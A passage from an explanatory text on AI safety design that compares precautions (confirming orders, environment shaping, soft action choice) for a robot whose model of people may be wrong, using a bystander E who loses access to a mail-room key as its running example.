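Asking before acting is cheaper than learning from complaints. Heitzig and Potham calculate how often a robot should make someone repeat an order before carrying it out. The person issues the wrong order with probability $\varepsilon$ each time, and the robot acts only after $k$ matching orders in a row, starting again if they don't match. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is

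$$\frac{\gamma^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\big)}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a true mistake rate of 10%, the best $k$ is 2, meaning one order and one confirmation. The table shows the result when the robot assumes a different rate.

| Mistake rate the robot assumes | Orders it requires | True chance that the person gets what they want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 0.891 |
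| 10% | 2 | 0.964 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.958 |

Overestimating people's mistakes loses almost nothing here, while assuming they make none loses 7 points, so asking is a good hedge against a wrong $\varepsilon$. But the robot asks the person who gives the orders, and that person may also have forgotten E.

The designer can also change the building instead of the robot. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) call this environment shaping. The robot shares sample routes, and a person estimates the harm they would do and makes small changes to the environment that don't interfere with the robot's task. In their example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. In E's case, somebody could hang a second key in the Common Area. E would then still get the mail even if the robot was wrong about E's access, goals and habits, or didn't know about E at all. Every other precaution in this section has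 to correct the robot's model or at least hedge against its errors. Changing the building can even remove harms that the robot couldn't have avoided in the original one. But it requires someone who knows about E and is allowed to hang up a key, and E may know the problem best but have no say over the building.

### Choosing less decisively

Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't always take the action that its calculation ranks first. It chooses each action $a$ with a probability proportional to

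$$2^{\,\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}$$

where $Q_r$ is the long-term human power, in bits, that the robot expects after the action. An action that looks 1 bit better is $2^{\beta_r}$ times as likely. With an infinite $\beta_r$ the robot always takes the best-looking action, and with $\beta_r=0$ it picks at random. Heitzig and Potham keep $\beta_r$ finite because some actions only seem to empower people, either because the model is wrong or because the measure leaves out something important about power.

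The same rule applies to the mail-room scores at a caring coefficient of 25, with points instead of bits. Each cell gives the true average score, then the share of trips that leave the key within E's reach.

| Robot's model | Always the best-looking room | $\beta_r=1$ | $\beta_r=0.2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 21.0, 100% | 20.6, 80% | 19.0, 51% |
| E missing | 19.0, 0% | 19.2, 11% | 18.7, 35% |
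| Everyone has the robot's access | 10.0, 0% | 13.3, 4% | 15.8, 23% |

Softer choice helps most when the model is badly wrong, and it hurts E a good deal when the model is right. Unlike most of the other precautions, it needs no idea of what the error might be. But it also gives some probability to actions that the robot correctly recognises as harmful, and that probability grows with the number of such actions. Suppose there is one good action and 100 bad ones, each 10 points worse. The robot does something bad about 0.5% of the time with $\beta_r=1$ and 93% of the time with $\beta_r=0.2$. Choosing at random is tolerable among rooms for a key but not among shell commands.

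Heitzig and Potham also consider a stricter rule, under which long-term human power must never fall below its starting level. This is closer to a penalty on losses, but they warn that there may be no action that satisfies it, which is the freezing problem again. Their 2026 paper has no experiment on $\beta_r$ and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper, so the case for soft choice as a hedge against wrong human models rests on argument.

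### Errors that leave no trace

None of the five precautions detects a bystander who is missing from the robot's model and has no way to complain. A sum over losses has no $V$ for E, and a robot that stays ready for new instructions will get none from E. Confidence in a prediction covers only people the robot already tracks. Soft choice puts the key within E's reach on 11% of trips, but the robot learns nothing from this. A complaint would reveal that E exists, but to complain, E has to know that a robot moved the key and whom to tell.

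They also fail to detect a wrong belief about an option that nobody has tried to use. If the robot wrongly believes that E's badge opens the emergency exit, and so blocks the other way out, its predictions of E's daily movements stay accurate until there is a fire.

When people adjust to the harm, they can make a wrong model look right. If the robot thinks E doesn't want packages, and E starts having the mail sent home instead, E will walk past the mail room every day, as the robot predicted.
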